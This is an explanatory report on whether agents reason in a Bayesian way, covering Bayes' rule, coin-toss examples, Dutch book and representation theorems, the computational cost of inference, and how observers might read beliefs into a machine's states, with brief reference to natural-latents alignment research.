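# Do agents reason in a Bayesian way, and does modelling their concepts with probability depend on the answer?

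## What it means to say that an agent reasons in a Bayesian way

Bayesian inference is a way of revising beliefs as evidence comes in. A reasoner starts with several hypotheses and a probability for each. When evidence arrives, the reasoner weights each hypothesis by how well it predicted that evidence, which shifts probability toward the better predictors. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century minister and mathematician.

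Bayesian theory began as an account of how people ought to reason. In the past few decades, cognitive scientists have begun to use it in earnest to describe how minds actually work, as the philosopher Michael Rescorla recounts in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024). Other researchers describe bacteria and neural networks in similar terms. An "agent" here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, including people, bacteria and neural networks. Researchers disagree about whether the Bayesian description captures how an agent works or only what it does.

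### Bayes' rule and a coin

For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule is:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. Dividing by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the posteriors of all the competing hypotheses add up to 1.

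A reasoner wants to estimate the bias of a coin that may be bent. The bias b is the chance that a toss lands heads, and each possible value of b between 0 and 1 is a hypothesis. The reasoner has no idea what the bias is and gives every value the same prior weight (a uniform prior). Ten tosses then produce 7 heads and 3 tails. A coin of bias b produces that sequence with probability b⁷(1 − b)³, which is the likelihood. Because the prior is uniform, the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood. It peaks at 0.7, where it is a little over twice as high as at 0.5 and about 340 times as high as at 0.2.

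To get the probability of heads on the next toss, the reasoner averages b over the posterior:

∫ b⁸(1 − b)³ db ÷ ∫ b⁷(1 − b)³ db = (1/1980) ÷ (1/1320) = 2/3

For h heads in n tosses, the same calculation gives (h + 1)/(n + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. Here it gives (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 67%. This is a little below the observed 70% because the flat prior pulls the estimate towards one half, as if the reasoner had seen one extra head and one extra tail.

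As Rescorla points out, scientists use "Bayes' rule" for both a theorem and a policy. The theorem relates the probabilities that an agent holds at a single moment, and it follows from the axioms of probability and the definition of conditional probability. The policy, which philosophers call conditionalization, is to adopt P(H | E) as the new probability for H after learning E. An agent can satisfy the theorem without following the policy. Suppose that on Monday an agent holds that 7 heads in 10 tosses would make another head 2/3 probable. On Tuesday it sees the 7 heads, adopts a probability of 0.9 instead, and adjusts all its other probabilities to agree with that. Its beliefs are coherent on both days, meaning that they satisfy the axioms, but the change between them was not Bayesian inference.

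### A device with two counters

Suppose a device has two counters, one for heads and one for tails, and each toss advances one of them. To give the probability that the next toss is heads, the device adds 1 to the heads count and divides by the total count plus 2. After 7 heads and 3 tails, it gives 8/12, or 2/3. Its answer matches the Bayesian reasoner's exactly after any sequence of tosses. But the device only stores two counts and does this arithmetic on them. It has no list of possible biases, assigns them no probabilities, and never multiplies anything by a likelihood.

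Other machines reach the same answer quite differently:

| Machine | What it stores | What it does with the tosses | Answer after 7 heads and 3 tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counter | Two whole numbers | Adds 1 to one of them at each toss | Exactly 2/3 |
| Grid | 101 possible biases (0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1) with a probability for each | Multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the toss, then rescales them to sum to 1 | 2/3 to six decimal places |
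| Sampler | The record of tosses | Picks a bias at random, simulates ten tosses, keeps the bias if exactly 7 land heads, and averages the ones it kept | With 1,100 picks, usually within 0.02 of 2/3 |

The sampler throws away ten out of every eleven picks on average, but something like it is often the only option. To compute a posterior exactly, a reasoner needs P(E), which can require a sum over more hypotheses than any physical system has time for. Statisticians therefore approximate the posterior, commonly from a limited number of random draws (a sampling approximation). So a theory can hold that the mind is Bayesian without holding that it gets the exact answer. Rescorla notes that in some Bayesian models in cognitive science the mind performs exact inference, while in others it uses a workable approximation.

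### Three claims

Someone who calls an agent Bayesian could mean any of three things.

- The behavioural claim: the agent's outputs match those of some Bayesian reasoner, whatever goes on inside. The counter and the grid satisfy this, and the sampler nearly does.
- The representational claim: the agent has internal states that stand for probabilities, and these states affect what it does. The grid is a clear case.
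- The process claim: the agent produces its posterior by steps that carry out Bayes' rule, exactly or approximately. The grid does this at every toss.

People who ask whether an agent is natively Bayesian usually mean the representational and process claims. One of these can also be true without the other. For example, an agent might hold definite degrees of confidence and act on them, but change them by copying whoever spoke last.

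The behavioural claim requires only that an agent's answers fit some prior and likelihood, and different choices of these can give different answers. For example, a reasoner who is sure from the start that the coin is either fair or two-headed will rule out the two-headed coin at the first tail. After the same ten tosses, this reasoner's probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2, which is just as Bayesian as 2/3. A match with one answer therefore shows little unless the researcher has fixed the prior and likelihood beforehand, or checks many answers against the same prior and likelihood.

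The counter is also a hard case, because it can be read as storing a probability distribution and updating it exactly. A coin's bias can fall in infinitely many intervals, and no finite machine can list a probability for each. Rescorla describes a way round this, parametric encoding, in which the machine stores a few numbers that fix the whole distribution. A Gaussian, or bell curve, needs only its mean and variance. The coin's posterior needs only the number of heads and the number of tails. Someone who knows that the prior was uniform can use these two counts to work out how probable it is that the bias lies between, say, 0.6 and 0.8. Adding 1 to the matching count after each toss turns the old posterior into the correct new one.

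That reading seems too generous. The device never uses the counts to answer a question about the bias, and it outputs only one fraction. An engineer who had never heard of Bayes could have built the same device just to get an estimate that would not jump to 100% after a single head. Still, looking inside the device cannot settle whether it reasons in a Bayesian way unless we also have a test for when a state represents a probability. Philosophers also disagree about how much we can learn about real mental states from a successful Bayesian model.

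### Marr's levels

In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr proposed that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The top level is the problem the system solves and why that is the right problem. A cash register adds because addition is the right way to combine prices. The middle level is the procedure and how the system represents its inputs and outputs. One register works on decimal digits and carries from right to left, while another works in binary. The bottom level is the physical machinery, such as gears or transistors.

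The behavioural claim belongs at Marr's top level, and the representational and process claims belong at the middle level. The behavioural claim fits only loosely, because Marr also wanted the top level to explain why the system solves the problem it does, and a match in outputs does not explain that. None of these claims is about the bottom level, because the counter, the grid or the sampler could be built from brass or silicon without changing whether it is Bayesian.

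If a neuroscientist looks at a brain and sees nothing resembling a table of probabilities, the brain may still be following a Bayesian procedure. To find out, we would have to work out what its machinery is computing. Similarly, we can't tell whether a chip is doing long division just by looking at it.

### Generative models, latent variables and concepts

A generative model is a probability distribution over observations together with the unobserved things that are assumed to produce them. In the coin example, the tosses are the observations and the bias is a latent variable, which the reasoner infers but never sees directly. In vision, a disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. The shading is the observation, and both the shape and the direction of the light are latent.

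An agent's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to observations, however it arrives at them. For the coin, it contains the probability the agent assigns to every possible sequence of heads and tails.

Different generative models can have the same predictive distribution. Suppose an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned along with another of the same colour. After 7 reds and 3 blues, the urn holds 8 red balls and 4 blue ones, so the chance of red next is 8/12. This scheme, called Pólya's urn, gives every sequence of reds and blues exactly the probability that the coin model gives the matching sequence of heads and tails. But the urn has no hidden bias, since anyone who has watched the draws knows its contents. So even from a complete record of an agent's predictions, we could not tell which latent variables the agent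 uses, or whether it uses any.

This report uses "concept" as the blog post *A Test Suite for Concepts* does, to mean an idea in the mind of an agent, whether human, alien or AI. A person who can pick a dog out of a line-up of mammals has a concept of dogs. The concept is good to the extent that it lets the person recognise new dogs and correctly predict how they will behave. The post covers only nouns and excludes purely mathematical ideas.

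Modelling a concept probabilistically usually means treating it as a latent (unobserved) variable, even when the concept is of something in plain view, like a ball. A companion post, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, argues that nobody strictly observes even one particular ball, because the mind receives only a stream of visual and perhaps tactile data and constructs the ball to make sense of it.

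### Where the question arises

In cognitive science, Bayesian models now cover perception, movement, navigation and much of higher thought. *Concepts in a probabilistic language of thought* presents concepts as reusable pieces of knowledge that people combine to describe situations, with each situation determining a probability distribution over what they expect to see. Machine-learning research focuses more on what a trained network has learned. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong et al. (2026) gave language models a few examples of a task that depended on an unstated number, and found small regions of the models' internal activity whose geometry tracked that number. This is evidence that the models represent the number, but further evidence would be needed to show that they hold probabilities over its possible values.

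The question also comes up in the work of John Wentworth and David Lorell, who research AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Wentworth came to it partly through the bacterium *E. coli*. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), the host Daniel Filan remarked that biologists talk of the bacterium as making inferences and having goals, but model it with simple dynamical systems, meaning equations for how quantities change over time. Wentworth replied that these models grow into huge systems, as hard to interpret as the inside of a neural net. He said the bacterium seems to be trying to do things, but there is no good way to work out what from the equations.

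Their current work concerns concepts that different minds share. People state their values in terms of their own concepts, such as trees or other people, so *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that an AI system cannot follow those values faithfully unless it has some internal counterpart to the concepts. The underlying hypothesis, set out on LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page, is that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same high-level concepts because the physical world lends itself to certain summaries. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) gives a formal version, which starts with two agents who each have a generative model. The agents agree on the predictive distribution over some observations but may use entirely different latent variables, and the problem is to find when one agent's latents translate into the other's. This set-up assumes that the agents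 are Bayesian, which people and language models may not be.

*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* takes up that worry. Its writer, who was studying Wentworth and Lorell's work and filling gaps in it, admits to having been frustrated that Wentworth would model people as Bayesian without justification. The writer asks whether Wentworth is claiming that every mind literally runs a probabilistic model of the world, updates it in a purely Bayesian way and always chooses the best action, and answers "No, definitely not". The writer doesn't hold that view either, and says there are plenty of counterexamples, but gives only one, which is that humans are not optimal. That is enough to rule out perfect Bayesian agents who always choose the best action. It counts less against the process claim, because that claim allows for approximation and because people can choose badly for reasons unrelated to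 how they update.

Instead of the strong view, the post defends some weaker claims, which it attributes to Wentworth. A probabilistic model can be useful even for very simple agents. A single bacterium probably does no deep reasoning about causes. But evolution has adapted its species to the conditions its ancestors met, so it acts somewhat as if it had a model of the world, which is at most a claim about its behaviour.

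The post makes a stronger claim about more advanced agents. It says they probably do form probabilistic models of the world, but in an "embedded" form that would not look Bayesian at first glance, with heuristics and approximations added to save resources. The wording shifts between two versions of this claim. One is that a Bayesian model approximates the agent's behaviour well, which could also be true of the two counters. The other, which is close to the full process claim, is that whatever runs inside the agent may be "isomorphic to Bayesian reasoning", meaning that its parts and steps correspond one for one to those of a Bayesian calculation.

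The post also predicts that a pure probabilistic model will fit an agent better the more selection pressure the agent has been under and the more resources it has. It argues that an agent cannot predict and steer the world well without a compact causal model of it. The counter is a difficult case for this argument because it predicts tosses perfectly with no model of a coin, but it can do so only because its task never varies. A device that had to deal with many coins, some bent in the same way, and with witnesses who sometimes misreport the tosses would need much more than two counters.

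## Theorems said to show that a good reasoner must be Bayesian

As Rescorla describes it, Bayesian decision theory requires a reasoner's degrees of belief to obey the axioms of probability and to change by conditionalization. It also requires the reasoner to choose by expected utility, which is the average value of an option's outcomes, weighted by how probable the reasoner considers each one. The usual arguments for these requirements rest on three theorems, one from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, one from Leonard Savage and one from Abraham Wald. People who expect evolution or training to produce Bayesian agents often rely on the same theorems, so it matters what the theorems assume.

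### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for one side whatever happens. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, remarked in passing in the 1920s that a cunning bettor could make a Dutch book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. De Finetti, an Italian mathematician, developed the idea independently.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, work through a simple case before they build Dutch books from language models' answers. An agent gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. For each outcome, the agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if that outcome happens, at a price in dollars equal to its probability. If a bookie sells it both tickets, the agent pays $1.10 and gets back $1, whichever outcome happens. If the agent's probabilities had been 0.4 and 0.5, the bookie would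 have bought both tickets from it for 90 cents and collected $1.

The same trick works against any set of betting prices that violates the probability axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows axiom by axiom. In 1955 Kemeny and Lehman separately proved the converse, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Without the converse, the argument would give no reason to obey the axioms, since agents who obeyed them might be just as vulnerable to a guaranteed loss.

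The theorem is secure, but deriving a rule about belief from it takes several assumptions. One is that the agent is willing to both buy and sell bets at its prices, though a real agent could refuse to bet. A confused bookie could also take the wrong side of the bets and give the incoherent agent a sure gain. According to the encyclopedia, incoherent prices do guarantee a loss if the agent must bet against an opponent who plays to win and makes no mistakes. Another assumption is that an agent who would accept each bet alone would accept them all together. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets, but not both.

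The argument also links belief too closely to betting prices. Suppose a person knows that a mathematical statement is either provable or contradictory, but has no idea which. A confidence of 0.5 seems sensible. Yet if the statement is provable, any price below $1 for a bet that pays $1 if it is true exposes the person to a sure loss. The encyclopedia concludes only that if an agent values bets by their expected payoff, incoherent beliefs will lead it to judge a set of bets fair when the set is bound to lose. This is a defect in how the agent evaluates options, even if it never meets a bookie.

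None of this covers learning. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with first pointing out, in 1967, that an agent can change its beliefs by a method other than conditionalization and still be safe from the basic Dutch book, provided its new beliefs are also coherent. One example is the agent that adopted 0.9 on Tuesday, when conditionalizing its Monday beliefs would have given 2/3.

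To exploit this agent, a bookie has to bet on both days. On Monday the bookie pays the agent 67 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the eleventh toss lands heads, but they cancel the sale unless the first ten tosses include exactly 7 heads. The bookie also sells the agent a ticket that pays 11 cents if there are exactly 7 heads. The fair price is 1 cent, which the agent pays, because a uniform prior gives that result a probability of 1/11. If some other number of heads comes up, the agent loses 1 cent. If there are 7, the agent makes 10 cents on the side bet, then pays 90 cents on Tuesday to buy back the ticket it sold for 67, and loses 13 cents overall. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, uses the same pattern of three bets to make the agent lose 2 cents in every case.

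This bookie has to know on Monday how the agent will change its mind, so an agent that departs from Bayes' rule unpredictably is much harder to exploit. The theorems about updating also make assumptions about what the agent might learn, as the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in a 2019 abstract on PhilArchive. Those for conditionalization assume that the possible pieces of evidence are mutually exclusive.

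Dutch book arguments therefore support at most the behavioural claim, and only for agents that trade at their own probabilities. If the device with two counters sold tickets on heads at 8/12 and on tails at 4/12, no bookie could guarantee a profit from it, on one day or over several.

### Savage's representation theorem

Savage, an American statistician, started from choices in general. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he imagined an agent that ranks acts, where an act is anything that assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Carrying an umbrella, for instance, assigns "dry but encumbered" to rain and to sunshine alike. His main conditions on the ranking are these:

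- The agent can compare any two acts, and if it ranks f above g and g above h, it ranks f above h.
- If two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states make no difference to which act ranks higher (the sure-thing principle).
- Swapping a worse consequence for a better one improves an act, whatever the state.
- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
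- The agent can divide the states as finely as it likes, for example by tossing a coin many times.

If a ranking meets the full set of conditions, there is a probability p for the states and a utility u for the consequences such that, for any acts f and g with finitely many possible consequences:

f ranks at least as high as g exactly when Σ p(s) u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s) u(g(s))

Each sum is over the states s if there are finitely many, and is replaced by an integral otherwise. According to *Savage's subjective expected utility model*, the probability is unique, and the utility is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

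The condition about fine division turns a ranking into numbers. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose someone would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than win it on any 716 of those sequences, but would rather win it on any 717 of them than if it rains. These preferences alone place their probability of rain between 716/1,024 and 717/1,024, or about 0.70.

Real agents may not have such a ranking. If "preference" means what an agent picks when it must pick something, the agent can compare any two acts, but its picks could still run in a circle, with f over g, g over h and h over f. If "preference" means a judgement about which option is better, the agent may have no view on many pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* discusses this doubt. Savage also needed infinitely many states and some very odd acts, such as one that results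 in a sunny picnic in a state where it rains all day. Later theorems assume less, including a 2018 result by Gaifman and Liu, mentioned in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory*, which reaches nearly the same conclusion with only two acts that each have the same consequence in every state.

An agent can meet every condition without computing an expected utility. The encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* says that the theory offers a way to assess the results of a decision procedure, and that rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximize expected utility, which is a claim about their behaviour.

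### Different beliefs behind the same choices

The philosopher Lyle Zynda gave a further reason for caution in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000). Whenever probabilities and expected utility account for an agent's preferences, a different kind of belief combined with a different rule of choice accounts for them equally well.

For example, suppose an agent's probability of rain is 0.7. If we replace each probability p with 9p + 1, rain gets 7.3 and no rain gets 3.7. These are not probabilities, even on a different scale, because a certainty gets 10 but the two alternatives add up to 11. Suppose the agent also follows a different rule of choice, subtracting 1 from each degree of belief before multiplying it by the utility. A bet with a utility of 10 if it rains and 0 otherwise then scores 6.3 × 10 = 63, and an option with a utility of 6 in any weather scores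 6.3 × 6 + 2.7 × 6 = 54. Ordinary expected utility gives 7 and 6. Every score is nine times the usual one, so the agent makes exactly the same choices.

One reply is that Zynda has only changed the units. The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends this view with a comparison to length. We could measure length on a scale where the length of two rods laid end to end is the product of their lengths instead of the sum. We would write the laws of physics differently, but the rods would be the same. In the same way, the 7.3 and the 0.7 can represent the same state of mind.

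That reply seems right about Zynda's example, but it doesn't cover another one. Suppose one person gives rain a probability of 0.7 and values a dollar at 1 unit in all weather. Another gives rain a probability of 0.5, but values a dollar at 1.4 units if it rains and 0.6 if it stays dry. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 0.7 units to both of them, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry is worth 0.3 to both. They will always make the same choices, even though they disagree about how likely rain is. Savage's probability is unique only because his formula gives each consequence the same utility in every state.

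The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that inference to the best explanation still favours reading the standard probabilities and utilities as the agent's real beliefs and desires. This is plausible for people, partly because we can ask them what they think about the weather. But much of the support then comes from this extra evidence, since choices alone would not tell us which of the two people we had met.

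### Wald's complete class theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied rules for turning data into decisions. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the truth is, and better for at least one possible truth. There seems to be no reason to use a dominated rule if the better one is no harder to use. Wald proved what is now called the complete class theorem: under certain conditions, every undominated rule is either Bayesian, meaning that it minimizes expected loss for some prior, or a limit of Bayesian rules.

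Suppose a coin is either fair or bent so that it lands heads 80% of the time. We see one toss and have to guess which coin it is. There are four simple rules:

| Rule | Error rate if fair | Error rate if bent | Prior probability of "bent" for which the rule is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always guess fair | 0% | 100% | Below 38% |
| Guess bent after heads, fair after tails | 50% | 20% | Between 38% and 71% |
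| Always guess bent | 100% | 0% | Above 71% |
| Guess fair after heads, bent after tails | 50% | 80% | None |

The last rule is dominated by the second, and no prior makes it the best choice. Each of the others is best for some range of priors.

The general proof for finitely many possibilities is geometric. We plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its error rates. Choosing between rules at random fills in the space between the points, giving a region with no dents. The undominated rules lie on its lower-left edge. We can draw a straight line through any point on that edge so that the whole region is on one side, and the slope of the line gives the prior.

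With infinitely many possibilities, however, undominated rules are not always Bayesian, though under some regularity conditions they are limits of Bayesian rules (reviewed in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, 2016). Such limits can be dominated, as Charles Stein showed. If we measure several unrelated quantities once each, with the same bell-curve noise, the obvious estimate of each is its own measurement. This is the limit of Bayesian estimates as the prior gets flatter. But with three or more quantities, a rule that pulls all the estimates towards a fixed point has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) restores an exact match between undominated and Bayesian rules by allowing priors that contain infinitely small probabilities.

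Wald's theorem comes closest to the behavioural claim, because a decision rule covers everything an agent would do with any data it might see. The result is still weak, because any prior will do. A machine that always guesses "fair" ignores the toss, yet it counts as Bayesian with a prior of, say, 10% for "bent". The second rule can be carried out without a prior. A mechanical flag that goes up when the coin lands heads would do it, and we could infer from the flag at most a prior for "bent" between 38% and 71%.

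### From theorems to selection

None of these theorems implies that actual agents are Bayesian. To predict that they are, we also have to assume that agents are under selection. An agent that breaks the rules misses out on money, food or accuracy that it could have had without giving up anything else, and evolution, training and competition tend to remove such agents. So the more pressure an agent has been under to predict and act well, the more closely its behaviour should match that of some Bayesian agent.

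The argument works best when an agent faces the same kind of prediction many times and is scored on each one. Suppose we train a predictor on many coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and penalize each prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The predictor that follows Laplace's rule of succession gets the lowest possible average penalty.

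But training corrects some errors more strongly than others. A predictor that uses the observed frequency as its forecast will give heads a 70% chance after 7 heads in 10 tosses, where the Bayesian answer is 67%. On average, that error adds less than 0.004 bits to its loss on the next toss, so training might barely correct it. After a single head, the predictor will give heads a 100% chance. A tail follows one time in three, and the loss is then infinite. We should expect training to fix the second error long before the first. We should also expect the trained predictor to suit the coins used in training, but it may not suit others.

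Selection also acts only on the options that arise, so a dominated rule can last indefinitely if no mutation or training step ever produces the rule that dominates it. Most environments also have no equivalent of a bookie who exploits incoherence as such. Animals can do well with inconsistent attitudes to situations they never meet together.

It can also be unclear which agent is supposed to end up Bayesian. Suppose a plant lives where 70% of years are wet and 30% are dry, and each of its seeds is suited to one kind of year and dies in the other. Making only wet-year seeds would give the plant the most surviving offspring on average, but its line would end in the first dry year. If a fraction x of the seeds suits wet years, the line's long-run growth is proportional to x^0.7 × (1 − x)^0.3 per year, which is highest when x is 0.7. Selection would therefore favour a mix of seeds that matches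 the probability of a wet year, although no seed represents a probability or chooses the type most likely to survive.

Finally, selection acts on an agent's behaviour and the resources it uses, and only indirectly on its method. By itself, selection therefore supports only the behavioural claim. Supporting the representational or process claim requires a further argument that explicit probabilities produce the behaviour with the fewest resources. They plainly don't in the case of two counters and one coin, but they might for an agent with many different tasks, depending on the resources Bayesian inference requires.

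### What inference costs

If an agent tracks 30 yes-or-no variables, a table with a probability for every combination of their values would have 2³⁰ entries, about a billion, and each extra variable would double it. But most variables in the world depend directly on only a few others. A Bayesian network links each variable to these few, called its "parents", and stores a probability for each combination of the parents' values. With at most three parents, a variable needs at most eight numbers, so 30 variables need at most 240. This supports the selection argument, because an agent with limited memory has good reason to store something like a network.

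Using the network is harder than storing it. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* (1990), Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network could also be used to quickly solve many other problems, including many in scheduling and logic, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has a set of switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". In the network, each switch has a probability of 1/2 of being on. Each condition has a variable whose parents are its three switches and which is true when the condition holds. A chain of further variables combines these, and the last variable in the chain is true only if all the conditions hold. The probability that this last variable is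 true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. No variable in this network has more than three parents, so limiting the number of parents keeps storage small without making inference easy.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard* (1993) that approximation doesn't avoid the difficulty in general. An answer of 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, but guaranteeing a smaller error for the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is also NP-hard. Sampling runs into this difficulty when the evidence is improbable. The sampler that estimated the coin's bias kept one pick in eleven. If it had to match 30 independent yes-or-no observations, each with probability 1/2, it would keep about one in a billion.

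When critics object that Bayesian inference is intractable, cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian often reply that the mind only approximates it. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that this reply fails because the proposed sampling algorithms also take exponential time in the general case. They don't deny that brains might run these algorithms.

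The objection applies to more than the claim that agents carry out Bayesian calculations. The problem is NP-hard whatever method an agent uses, so an agent that gave the same answers as a Bayesian on every network would face the same difficulty, even if it used heuristics without probabilities. So would an agent that wanted to avoid every Dutch book, because it would have to recognize every logical truth.

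These results concern the worst case, though, and the problems that agents actually face may have structure that makes inference easier. If the network is a tree, in which each variable has at most one parent, exact inference takes time proportional to the number of variables. Networks that are close to trees are manageable as well. Kwisthout and his co-authors recommend that modellers make this reply precise by identifying the features of a problem that make inference fast when they are small, and then checking that those features are small in the situations where people reason well. A Bayesian model of this kind also predicts where people should start to fail, which experimenters can test.

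## The difference between doing Bayesian inference and only seeming to

Selection supports at most the behavioural claim, and an observer can make that kind of claim about almost anything. Rescorla, adapting an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, imagines explaining why a lectern stays still by saying it wants to be in the best place in the universe and is confident it is already there. This predicts the lectern's behaviour perfectly but is worthless as an explanation, because the supposed beliefs add nothing to what inertia already explains. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* makes a related criticism of Bayesian neuroscience, that a theory flexible enough to cover candle flames as well as brains may have little substance.

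### Trading beliefs against costs

Even when an agent plainly responds to evidence, its behaviour may not reveal its prior. Suppose a warehouse robot's camera picks up an ambiguous shape, and the robot has to decide whether to brake. It does best on average if it brakes when

likelihood ratio × prior odds × cost ratio > 1

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the image if there is an obstacle, divided by its probability if there is none. Multiplying it by the prior odds of an obstacle gives the posterior odds. The cost ratio is the cost of hitting an obstacle divided by the cost of stopping when there is none.

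One robot starts with odds of 1:9 that there is an obstacle and treats a collision as nine times as bad as a needless stop. Another starts with even odds and treats the two mistakes as equally bad. For both robots, the prior odds multiplied by how many times worse a collision is equals 1, so both brake whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1. They will keep making the same choices however many images they see, because each image multiplies both robots' odds by the same amount. But when the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, the first robot assigns an obstacle a probability of 10% and the second assigns it 50%.

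Colombo and Seriès point out in *Bayes in the Brain* that the best response depends on the prior, the likelihood and the costs together. To tell the robots apart, an experimenter has to fix one of these. If the warehouse owner sets the cost ratio at 3:1 and both robots adopt it, the first will brake only when the likelihood ratio is above 3, and the second will brake when it is above 1/3. A third robot might have no prior or costs, only a rule to brake when the likelihood ratio is above 1, so it would have nothing to adjust when the owner set the cost ratio.

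### What a Bayesian model can rationalize

Economists say that a Bayesian model rationalizes someone's behaviour if a Bayesian with some prior and likelihood would behave the same way. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, showed that for any behaviour in an experiment, some Bayesian model rationalizes it, unless something restricts what the subjects believe about the experiment itself. This includes behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubborn attachment to old beliefs.

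For example, suppose an experimenter says that a bag holds either mostly red balls or mostly blue ones, then shows a subject ten balls from it, eight of them red. A subject who still thinks the two kinds of bag are equally likely may be reasoning correctly, despite seeming to have failed to learn. If the subject suspects that the experimenter would have shown the same ten balls whatever was in the bag, the subject should learn nothing from them.

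Shmaya and Yariv also found that Bayesian updating has testable implications if the experiment restricts what subjects can suspect, perhaps by generating the information on the spot. For example, the probability axioms require a prior to equal the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how probable the agent considers each outcome. Suppose the experimenter draws a ball in full view from a bag that the subject knows contains only red and blue balls. If the subject's confidence in some hypothesis would rise from 50% to 60% after a red ball and to 70% after a blue one, no prior and likelihood can account for both increases. If the subject thought the bag might also contain green balls, a Bayesian model could fit by assuming that a green ball would have lowered the subject's confidence.

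### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

Another approach is to look at what happens inside the agent. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, give a formal criterion for when we can treat a machine's physical states as beliefs. An observer chooses a set of hypotheses, a likelihood for each input under each hypothesis, and an interpretation map, which assigns a probability distribution over the hypotheses to every state of the machine.

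The interpretation is consistent if the physical change caused by each input matches the Bayesian update. In a machine without randomness, suppose input s takes the machine from state y to state y′. Then for every hypothesis h:

ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) / P(s | y)

Here ψ is the interpretation map, φ is the likelihood, and P(s | y) is the overall probability of the input under the belief assigned to y. In other words, we get the same belief whether we let the machine change and then interpret its new state, or interpret its old state and then apply Bayes' rule ourselves. If the old belief gave the input zero probability, the new belief can be anything.

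The two-counter device meets this criterion if we read its counts as the posterior from a uniform prior, because each toss then changes that posterior exactly as Bayes' rule would.

But other readings of the same counters are also consistent. Virgo and his co-authors describe one in which the coin has only two possible biases, 75% and 25%:

| Hypotheses about the coin | Belief at 7 heads and 3 tails | Belief after one more head | Implied chance of heads at 7 and 3 |
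| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any bias from 0 to 1, uniform prior | Proportional to b⁷(1 − b)³ | Proportional to b⁸(1 − b)³ | 67% |
| Bias of 75% or 25%, even prior odds | 81:1 in favour of 75% | 243:1 in favour of 75% | 74% |
| Certainly fair | Certainly fair | Certainly fair | 50% |

Every possible prior over the bias gives a consistent interpretation, because a reasoner starting from any of them would need to remember only the numbers of heads and tails. The last row is a trivial interpretation, which every machine has, in which the belief never changes.

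If the device's output of 2/3 is its probability of heads, it is reasonable to prefer the first row, but the criterion depends only on how the states change, not on the outputs. Virgo and colleagues accept that a machine's internal dynamics alone cannot determine which interpretation is correct. They leave open whether something else could, such as the designer's intentions or what evolution selected for.

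The criterion is also too strict. A machine with finitely many states has only trivial interpretations if it is so noisy that any state can follow any other after any input. More generally, an agent that approximates Bayes' rule will usually violate an exact equation, and many theories of the brain involve approximation. Virgo and his co-authors expect similar equations to exist for approximate inference but don't give them.

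The observer's freedom also affects an older argument, made by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby in 1970, that anything that controls a system well (a "good regulator") has to be a model of it. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues proved something similar for any agent that keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. These beliefs only divide the environment's states into possible and impossible, without assigning them probabilities.

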